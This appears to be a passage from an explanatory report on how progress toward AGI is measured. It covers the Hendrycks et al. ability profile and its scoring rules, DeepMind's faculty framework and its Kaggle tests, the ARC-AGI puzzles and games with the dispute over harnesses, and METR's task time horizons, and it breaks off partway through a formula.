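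AI has already helped to produce results that would count as exceptional for a person. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes ten days in November in which AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, and to develop a possible framework for a quantum theory of gravity. People still chose the problems and supplied the initial strategies. The Riemann hypothesis had also already been stated precisely, whereas Einstein had to find the theory itself. The work on gravity is closer to what Hassabis has in mind, but a theory of gravity also has to agree with observations, so a computer can't verify it just by checking each line, as it can with a proof.

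## Scoring AI against a profile of human mental abilities

Google DeepMind's levels of AGI left open which tasks a general system should be able to do. Psychologists have studied a similar question about people for more than a century, and two groups have used their findings to design tests for AI. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors published the first proposal, *A Definition of AGI*, in October 2025. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. An AI gets a single score from 0% to 100% across ten mental abilities, and 100% means AGI.

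The score leaves out physical skills, and Hendrycks and his co-authors don't intend it to predict which jobs AI will automate. They name other milestones separately and think some could come before or after AGI. "Recursive AI", for example, could do all AI research and development without human help, and "replacement AI" would do almost every task, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people.

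### Where the ten abilities come from

The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory summarises a pattern in people's scores on many different mental tests. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the rest, and scores on some tests are especially closely related. For example, a person's vocabulary predicts how they will do in a history quiz better than it predicts how well they can rotate shapes in their head.

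Researchers use a statistical method, factor analysis, to turn this pattern into a list of abilities. They assume that a few hidden abilities, or factors, affect many test scores. Each test has a "loading" on each factor, which measures how closely the two are related. If two tests have only one factor in common, with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, their scores should have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Researchers can observe only the correlations, so they work backwards to a small set of factors and loadings that would produce them. They then look at which tests load on each factor and decide what ability it represents.

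The factors are also correlated with one another, so researchers can repeat the analysis on the factors themselves. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) describes the resulting hierarchy, which has dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and processing speed above them, and a single general factor, *g*, at the top. Almost all the major IQ tests now follow this scheme. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers had mostly ignored the scheme, because they were arguing about general intelligence without using the definition psychologists already had.

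### The tests and the scores

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted CHC's broad abilities into ten categories worth ten percentage points each. They scored OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history and culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Everything from recognising letters to writing essays | 6 | 10 |
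| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems, planning, and working out what other people know | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Keeping information in mind and changing it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new information and retaining it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without making things up | 4 | 4 |
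| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

To test long-term memory storage, an examiner gives the AI something new to learn, such as a phone number, a limerick or a 3,000-word story. After 48 hours' worth of other experiences, the examiner asks about it in a new session, so that the AI can't look back at the earlier text. Internet search and other external tools are switched off. If the task is to remember a list of 10 to 20 words, the AI has to recall at least 90% of them, and at least 90% of the words it gives must be correct. Of the ten points available, exact recall is worth three, remembering the gist of stories and events three, and linking new pieces of information, such as names and faces, four. Neither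 model earned any of these points.

Most points depend on reaching a threshold, and some thresholds are well above what an average adult could reach. For induction, the ability to work out a rule from examples, the AI solves pattern puzzles called Raven's matrices, some in pictures and some in words. Each format earns nothing below the human median, one point from the 50th percentile and two from the 90th, so only about one person in ten could get full marks. Another task is to generate a short video of a grizzly bear catching a fish. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that people need tools to make complicated images, but they include such tasks because they consider turning ideas into new images an important part of general intelligence today. They say that 100% describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, rather than simply anyone with a degree. They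 didn't publish scores for any people, so it's unclear how far below 100% a typical graduate would be.

Nobody appears to have published a full score for a 2026 model. The website of *A Definition of AGI* lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. One reason may be that people have to assess the definition's tasks by hand instead of scoring them automatically. This lets examiners replace a test that has leaked or become too easy, but grading a new model takes a lot of work, and two examiners might give it different totals.

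GPT-5's scores show where a newer model would have to improve. The three memory abilities account for 22 of its 43 missing points, speed for seven and visual processing for six. Mathematics accounts for none, so further progress there could not raise the total. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, which *A Definition of AGI* tests with a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a related benchmark, suggest that a current model could pass this test, but that would add only one point.

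### Averages and bottlenecks

GPT-5's total of 57% is the simple average of its scores on the ten abilities. Its zero for memory storage lowers the total by only about six points, from the 63% it averages on the other nine. A model with full marks on those nine would score 90% and still remember nothing from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues use this example and compare the model's condition to amnesia. They think an AI, like an engine, is limited by its weakest part, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

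Other ways of combining the scores give low ones more influence. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so one zero makes the result zero. The harmonic mean (ten divided by the sum of 1/score) gives low scores even more influence, and the minimum is just the lowest score. The table shows the result of each method for the published scores. The last column uses a hypothetical case from Fourati, in which GPT-5's memory storage score rises from 0% to 30% and nothing else changes.

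| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 30% for memory storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 27% | 57% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Minimum | 0% | 0% | 30% |

The improvement in memory raises the ordinary average by three points and the geometric mean by 54. Improving auditory processing from 60% to 90% would also raise the ordinary average by three points.

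Fourati thinks the ordinary average is too forgiving, because it lets strong abilities make up for missing ones, while the strictest rules ignore real progress. His alternative uses the generalised mean of the scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. It becomes the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0 and the harmonic mean at −1, and gets closer to the minimum as *p* falls further. Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This reduces GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. (His starting figure for GPT-5 is one point above the published total.)

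These results depend partly on how Fourati handles zeros. He replaces each zero with about a millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% instead of 0%. If he had used one hundredth of full marks, the published scores would give a geometric mean of about 39% and put his combined measure at about 36%. No memory test could reliably tell those two replacement scores apart.

A zero may also mean only that a model missed a threshold. To earn any points for avoiding made-up answers, a model must give them less than 5% of the time on a test of factual questions, so one that made up answers 6% of the time would get the same zero as one that always did. Fourati also tries geometric means within each ability, which cuts GPT-5's reasoning score from 70% to 19% or 5%, depending on the weights, largely because of its zero for adaptation. This calculation treats a zero as a complete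 lack of the ability, even when a model narrowly missed the threshold.

As further support, Fourati points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, since there is no reason for percentages on such different scales to match.

The choice of rule doesn't affect when a system counts as AGI. No ability can score more than 100%, so each of these rules gives an overall score of 100% only when every ability scores 100%. The choice only affects how close a system seems to be before then. The threshold therefore works much like Metaculus's lists, where the date depends on when a system passes the last remaining task.

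### Weights, human categories and tools

Weighting the abilities equally is also a choice. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics together made up half the total, GPT-5 would score 68%. If memory storage counted double, it would score 52%. The weights within each ability are just as debatable. Planning is worth one point, as is keeping a musical beat, while generating images and video is worth three.

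Hendrycks and colleagues agree that other weights could be reasonable. Reasoning tests predict people's performance on many other mental tasks, which might justify giving reasoning more weight, but they may not predict AI's performance in the same way. They chose equal weights because they don't know which abilities matter most in a machine.

Factor analysis describes how abilities vary among people, and they may vary differently among machines. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and none for memory storage, a combination that would be extraordinary in a person. Scores on different tests tend to rise together across AI models, but studies cited in *A Definition of AGI* link this to the amount of computing power used in training. Computing power might not produce the same groups of abilities that psychologists find in people.

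The total also depends on how the abilities are divided. Three of the ten are kinds of memory, and GPT-5 earned only eight of their 30 points. If memory counted as one ability and the resulting eight abilities had equal weights, its score would rise from 57% to 65%.

Hendrycks and colleagues defend the human categories by noting that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. The categories can also serve as a checklist even if machine abilities are organised differently, because examiners test each ability directly instead of inferring it from the others.

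Workarounds complicate the comparison with people. A model with poor long-term memory can keep a whole project in its context window, the text it can take in at one time. A model that remembers facts unreliably can search the web. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and warns that they can make a system look more general than it is. Rereading the whole context for each task takes a lot of computation and, according to the paper, probably won't work for projects that build up weeks of context. The paper favors a memory that keeps learning, perhaps through a module that adjusts the model as it gains experience.

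This is why most of their memory tests forbid external tools. But people rely on notebooks and calendars, and an AI assistant that saves notes and reads them later might do the same job well enough. The rules don't specify whether an assistant's own saved notes count as an external tool. If they do, a system that remembers its users well in practice could still get zero for memory storage.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several definitions of AGI, rates this one highly for its long history of human testing and its clearly stated human baseline. It also finds the definition ambiguous about whether a system has to act on its own initiative or only do each task when asked. At least one memory test does require initiative. The AI must apply a user's preferences a week later without a reminder, but this test is worth only one point.

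### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind proposed a second profile in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Legg and Morris, who had worked on the levels of AGI, were among them. They thought that existing tests, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, covered too little of human thinking and lacked sound comparisons with people. Their framework has eight basic faculties:

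- **Perception:** taking in information from the senses, or from text.
- **Generation:** producing speech, text, movements and computer actions.
- **Attention:** concentrating on what matters.
- **Learning:** gaining knowledge and skills from experience or teaching.
- **Memory:** storing information and retrieving it later.
- **Reasoning:** drawing valid conclusions.
- **Metacognition:** knowing about one's own thinking, and monitoring and controlling it.
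- **Executive functions:** planning, resisting impulses and switching between approaches.

Two more faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

Burnell and colleagues list memory as a single faculty because the split between short-term and long-term memory describes the human brain and may not suit a machine. They leave out speed because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as thinking, but they want testers to measure it for every faculty.

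Their procedure has three stages. Testers first give the AI a wide range of tasks that target particular faculties. The AI's developers must not have seen the questions, and an independent auditor checks both the questions and the results. A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, testers calculate the percentage of people the AI outperforms on each faculty. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a US high-school diploma. This is a lower bar than in DeepMind's earlier grid, which compared AI with skilled adults.

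Burnell and colleagues don't set a score at which a system becomes AGI. They say that a system below the human median on any of the ten faculties would probably struggle with some real-world tasks, and that one above the median on all ten would probably do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, but the researchers would still want more evidence before drawing conclusions, because even a good sample can't include the full range of human ability.

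If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would score above the median on all of them. In people the faculties are correlated, which makes this more common. If scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, the figure would be one in 11. A system could therefore fall short of the median on one faculty and still have a more even profile than most people in the sample.

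Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind also treat tools differently from Hendrycks and colleagues. They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't reveal how their products work and the model may be hard to separate from the software around it. They recognise that a model would then seem to become more intelligent whenever someone improved that software, even if the model itself hadn't changed. Some tests would also stop measuring what they were meant to. A history quiz, for example, would test search rather than memory if the AI could look up events online. Burnell and colleagues suggest deciding test by test which tools to allow, and at least giving the human participants the same ones.

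The paper illustrates the method with profiles of three imaginary systems. Profiling real systems would need better tests, especially of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### The Kaggle competition

To get more tests, DeepMind ran a competition on Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science contests. According to the announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), entrants had from 17 March to 16 April 2026 to design a test for one of five faculties: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition. Prizes totalled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the two best entries per faculty and $25,000 for each of the four best overall.

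*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes one entry that tested planning by asking models to assign employees to shifts. Standard software can calculate the best possible schedule, so the test can award partial credit, from 0 to 100, by comparing the model's schedule with the best one. The problems range from 105 to 3,360 slots, and a program can generate new ones, which makes it harder for models to memorise the answers.

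| Model | Small problems | Medium problems | Large problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 |
| Average of all models tested | 81.5 | 58.3 | 28.6 |

These four models had the best overall scores. All of them did worse as the problems grew, but at different rates. Claude Opus 4.6 was last of the four on small and medium problems and second on large ones, so a test of only one size would have ranked them differently. The results don't show how the models compare with people, who would also find it hard to fill 3,360 slots without software.

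Turn Bench, which won a prize for executive functions, used games that people find easy. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by one of its two creators, describes a farming game in which the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through, so the player may need a new plan. In one game, a Claude Haiku model had spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. The model wrote that this was "a critical mistake", but then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building.

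The other game is a simplified Pokémon battle between two teams of three creatures. The player has to discover which creatures do well against which opponents, and in some versions these matchups change halfway through. Qwen3-30B found an ideal match on its third turn, then wasted turns rechecking worse ones. It committed to a plan on about turn 13, just as the pattern reversed, and then failed to look for a new match. All five people who tried the games found them quite trivial. This suggests that the games aren't unreasonably hard, but five people are far too few to place a model on a human percentile scale.

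The same creator suggested testing metacognition through bets instead of asking a model how confident it is. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and declining to answer scores zero. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer only when it estimates more than a 75% chance of being right, so its choices would show how confident it was. This could reveal a model whose reported doubt is accurate but doesn't affect its decisions.

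Another entrant did build a metacognition test and tried it on seven models. In *Prajna-Bench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 0.58, and Gemma 3 27B scored lowest, at 0.30. Without human scores on the same questions, it is hard to know whether 0.58 is poor or fairly good.

*AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion article from nocode.tech, criticizes the judging because a grand prize went to an entry that critics called "blatant AI slop". Even if AI wrote the entry, that alone wouldn't show that its test was bad.

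The entries tested models from early 2026 or before, so newer models may do much better. Turn Bench's creator also doubts how much the results show about any model, since a different prompt can change a model's score and success in a small game may not carry over to useful work. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long projects, but they also acknowledge that researchers still need to measure how closely each faculty in their framework is related to performance on real tasks.

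## The ARC-AGI tests of learning new tasks

Burnell and colleagues treat learning as one of ten faculties, but François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. By that definition, one system is more intelligent than another if it becomes skilled at a wider range of unfamiliar tasks with less built-in knowledge and less practice.

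Chollet objects to ordinary tests because developers can "buy" skill. With unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, they can make a system as good as they like at a particular task, but its score won't show how well it would cope with a different one. For example, OpenAI's 2018 program for Montezuma's Revenge played well after a vast amount of practice but could do nothing else. A test of intelligence in Chollet's sense therefore needs tasks that the system hasn't practised and its developers haven't seen. The tasks should also rely only on knowledge nearly everyone has.

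*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is just learning efficiency, but accepts that learning efficiency is one sign of it. The tests are therefore informative, but not a complete measure of intelligence.

### Puzzles with a hidden rule

Chollet's own test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Chollet designed 1,000 puzzles by hand and kept 600 of them hidden, according to *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The puzzles involve no language and assume only basic knowledge of objects, shapes and simple physics.

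An invented puzzle in the same style might have two examples. In the first, a blue square at the top of the grid moves to the bottom. The rule could be "move the square to the bottom row" or "turn the grid upside down". In the second example, a red square starts at the top, above a grey bar, and ends up resting on the bar, which hasn't moved. That rules out both ideas. A better guess is that coloured squares fall until something stops them. The new grid has two yellow squares in one column with nothing below them, so the solver should draw them stacked at the bottom. Neither example showed a stack, but a person who has understood the rule can easily apply it to one.

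ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept this format but combined several rules or steps in one puzzle. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that a typical person needs about 30 seconds for a puzzle from the first version and 300 seconds for one from the second. Typical people average 60% on the second version, and at least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

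### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying actions and seeing what changes, then plan a way to reach the goal. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

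Each game has several levels. Random play occasionally beats the first level. In a game called ls20, for example, it does so once in 355 attempts. Later levels combine what the player has learned so far, and the designers required that random play beat them less than once in 10,000 attempts. There are 25 public games for demonstration and 110 private ones for testing. The private games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones.

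Ten members of the public tried each candidate game at a test centre in San Francisco. The ARC Prize Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. Successful attempts took a median of about eight minutes. When the foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means at least two people finished each one, not that a typical person would finish them all.

### Scoring actions against people

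Version 3 measures how few actions a player needs. Thinking is free. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they took and uses the one in the middle as the human baseline. The AI's score for the level is

(human actions ÷ AI actions)²

Squaring makes waste expensive. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. In practice, testers stop a run at five times the human figure to save money. An AI that beats the baseline can earn up to 115% for a level, a limit that stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. (The paper's formula applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132%, but its text says 115%.)

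Later levels count for more. The table works through an invented game with five levels.

| Level | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0% | 5 |

The weighted total is 7.03 out of 15, so the AI scores 47% for the game. Because it didn't finish the last level, it could not have scored more than 10/15, or 67%, however efficiently it played the others. The overall result is the average across all games.

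Under these rules, a model can score 63% by finishing every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline on most levels and failing the rest, so the score is not the percentage of games it beat. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The baseline leaves out everyone who failed to complete a level, so it is a higher standard than an ordinary person's performance.

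### The scores from 2020 to 2026

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI systems for years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The team MindsAI achieved the top competition score in 2024, 55.5%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Language models did badly until developers trained them to reason at length before answering. By November 2026, several had reached 98.5%.

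Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose much faster, from almost nothing to well above the average person's in about a year. OpenAI's o3 scored about 3% in April 2025. That December, ARC Prize scored the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, at 37.6%, while a system that the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro reached 54%. ARC Prize lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% in November.

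Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose within months. When the test launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. A model could get that score by completing only the first of five levels in about four of the 55 games used to test commercial models, if it did so as efficiently as people. The table shows later scores. The standard harness gives every model the same simple software, while the adapted harness uses the developer's own system for keeping track of earlier work.

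| Model | Date | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

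Sources differ on Fable 5.2's standard score. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gave 79%, while Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (December 2026) reported 81.2%. ARC Prize lists the model's 97.7% without naming the harness, but that score is almost certainly from the adapted harness because it is so far above both standard scores.

### Two harnesses, two scores

With either harness, the model receives the state of the game and replies with a move. The harnesses differ in how much information from earlier turns the model can use to choose its next move.

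OpenAI looked into this in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. It found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, though the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. Once this record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI ran the public games again, this time keeping the private reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on these games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

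ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra in both ways. The standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted harness, which ARC Prize calls a "Provider Adapter", preserves the model's reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with the adapted harness for about $19,000 and 62.7% with the standard one for about $26,000, so remembering earlier work was both cheaper and more effective. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapted harness even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", so a usable record of the game seems to have mattered more than long reasoning before each move.

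One argument for the standard harness is fairness, since a difference between two scores is more likely to reflect the models if every model gets the same software. When OpenAI introduced Astra, many reports compared its 99.9% score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. The comparable score for Astra was 62.7%, as TNW later explained when it corrected its coverage.

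ARC Prize also worries that people will build their own understanding of the games into the software. In early tests, it hired researchers to write harnesses after seeing three of the public games. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The improvement on the first game came largely from human preparation. ARC Prize would rather test models the way it tests people, who start with no knowledge of the games.

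That is a good reason to distrust a harness written for ARC-AGI-3, but it barely applies to the Provider Adapter, which contains no advice about the games and uses settings that any OpenAI customer can turn on. OpenAI says it trains and sells its models to work with these settings, so a test without them measures the models in a setup few customers use. The human testers could also remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, so denying the model that memory makes the comparison with people less fair, even if it makes the comparison between models fairer.

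The standard harness may also suit some developers' models better than others', even though the setup is uniform. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, part of the argument was whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had.

ARC Prize now publishes both a standard score, which measures how well a model learns a game when it has to manage its own notes, and an adapted score, which measures how well it learns with the memory its developer designed for it. The models' ranking also depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness but trails it slightly on the adapted one. The adapted score is more relevant to whether an AI system can learn such games as efficiently as people, because nobody has to use the model without its memory.

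Other software can help weaker models a great deal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to ARC Prize's open competition that uses a freely available Qwen model without internet access. Its agents test a guess about a game with a few moves, then save confirmed rules and rejected ideas in files. The entry scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, running for nine hours on a single graphics processor. Unlike the Provider Adapter, this software was built for the contest, so the score reflects the ability of the whole system more than that of the model alone.

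### What the low scores measured

The memory problem casts some doubt on the very low scores of March 2026, which ARC Prize had presented as evidence that models couldn't explore, plan and revise their ideas in unfamiliar settings. The models may have scored low partly because the software kept making them forget.

Vision may also have played a part. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games using short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.4% on the official test, cleared every level of all five. The text games were not exact copies, because some of the original puzzles are spatial by nature. Clearing a level is also easier than clearing it in few moves, which the official score rewards. ARC Prize argues that seeing the grid can't be the main obstacle, since models sometimes did very well on the same grids when given a hand-made strategy.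 Both findings make sense if models could read the grids well enough to follow a strategy but found it harder to work one out themselves.

### Has training bought the skill?

Chollet's worry that training can produce skill without general intelligence also applies to his own tests. A developer who has not seen the hidden puzzles can have a model invent millions of similar ones, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning.

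The foundation believes this has happened with the first two versions, whether or not developers intended it. Its best evidence comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The puzzles represent colours as numbers, and the model's reasoning correctly matched green to 3 and magenta to 6. The prompt had not mentioned ARC or explained which number stood for which colour, so the model must have learned this in training. This shows that the model was familiar with the format, but not how much that raised its score.

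Version 3 is harder to prepare for because its private games differ from the public ones. A developer could still train on large numbers of invented games, and ARC Prize can't inspect the training data of commercial models. The jump from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months could reflect a better ability to learn, extensive practice on similar games, or both. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which shows that it learned the private games quickly. It doesn't show how much Astra had practiced beforehand, which Chollet's definition of intelligence takes into account.

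### Hurdles that get replaced

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It holds that an AGI should be able to pass each version of its test, but it doesn't regard passing any one version as proof of AGI. When the best systems have passed one version, ARC Prize builds another around something they still do badly.

The results support the second half of that idea. In October 2026, an updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on the first version and 78.1% on the second, but only 5.8% on the third. Its second score was well above the human average, but taking that as a sign of general learning ability would have been badly misleading about the third test. Very narrow programs can also do fairly well. Faisal mentions a model with just 76 million parameters that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's competition leaderboard. That is about 12 times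 o3's score, though on a different set of puzzles, and nobody would call it more general than o3.

It is less certain that each hurdle is necessary. A system that can't learn a game most people can manage lacks something people have, but the harness dispute shows that a model can fail because of the software around it, so a low score is convincing only if the system had a fair chance to use its abilities.

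After Astra scored 99.9%, ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and co-founder Mike Knoop said there wasn't enough evidence to call it AGI. Critics see this as changing the standard after a model has met it. Chollet's 2019 paper presented ARC as a measure of general, human-like "fluid intelligence", the ability to reason about new problems. In March 2026, the foundation wrote that its official leaderboard should help the public see how close models were to human-level general intelligence. Six months later, a model had reached the top of that leaderboard, but the foundation said models still fell short of that level.

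ARC Prize can reply that only the test has changed. Its definition of AGI still follows Chollet's idea of efficient learning, and it had said that the gap between AI and people would keep changing and require new versions. It released a preview of version 3 in July 2025, only months after o3 scored 3% on version 2, so it was not simply reacting to high scores on version 2. The main change it made to version 3 after launch was to publish results from developers' own harnesses, which helped the models.

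That is a fair defence against the charge of bad faith. But a series of tests with no final version can't show that AI has reached AGI, only that it still falls short in some way. In its report on the 2025 competition, the foundation described its aim as making tests that are "easy for humans, hard for AI". That aim does suggest a natural end, when nobody can come up with such a test any more. Legg's search for ordinary mental tasks that a system can't do would end in much the same way.

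ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize hopes to release in the first quarter of 2027, may not fit that pattern. Faisal reports that it will require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes its subject as open-ended innovation. In March 2026, when models could barely play the games in version 3, the foundation had already named the lack of major innovation as a reason that AI fell short of AGI. But most people rarely come up with a major new idea. ARC-AGI-4 will fit the pattern if it requires small inventions that an ordinary person could make in a few minutes. If it requires more, it will be closer to Hassabis's Einstein test, and a model could fail it despite learning everyday skills as well as anyone.

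## Measuring progress by the length of task an AI can complete

People who finish an ARC-AGI-3 game usually need only a few minutes, so the benchmark can't show whether an AI could keep a project going for weeks. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo (2023) proposed grading AI by how long the work would take a person. Ngo calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most mental tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task and the AI has no time limit.

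| Time the experts have | Examples of tasks on which the AI must beat them |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognising objects, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text, blurring part of a photograph |
| 1 hour | Sitting exams, diagnosing patients, learning the rules of a new game |
| 1 day | Negotiating business deals, reviewing scientific papers, developing new apps |
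| 1 month | Founding a startup, becoming proficient in a new field, writing an operating system |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

This definition puts weak and strong AGI on one scale. A system that beats experts only at tasks lasting seconds or minutes is near the weak end, and one that beats them at tasks lasting a year is at the strong end. In 2023 Ngo thought existing systems were 1-second AGIs, were close to 1-minute AGIs, and would need a couple of years to become 1-hour AGIs. Like Google DeepMind's percentile levels, the definition doesn't specify how many tasks count as "most".

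### How METR measures a time horizon

Testing a system on most mental tasks would be a huge job. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) explains how METR made a narrower version of the idea measurable. METR began with 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a person anywhere from about a second to about 30 hours. For example, picking out a certain type of file from a list of names takes three seconds, fixing the input to a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

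METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of the task. AI agents then tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, the researchers fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that shows how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

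Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a person. For each agent, the fit gives the time horizon, *h*, and *β*, which sets how steeply *p* falls as *t* increases. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is 50%.

A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, not how long the AI works alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

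### What a stricter reliability standard does

Half the attempts at a task as long as the horizon fail, so METR also publishes the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes both figures for GPT-5 on the original tasks: 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes) at 50%, and 25 minutes at 80%. These are enough to recover the whole curve. The formula can be rearranged to give the odds of success:

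p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

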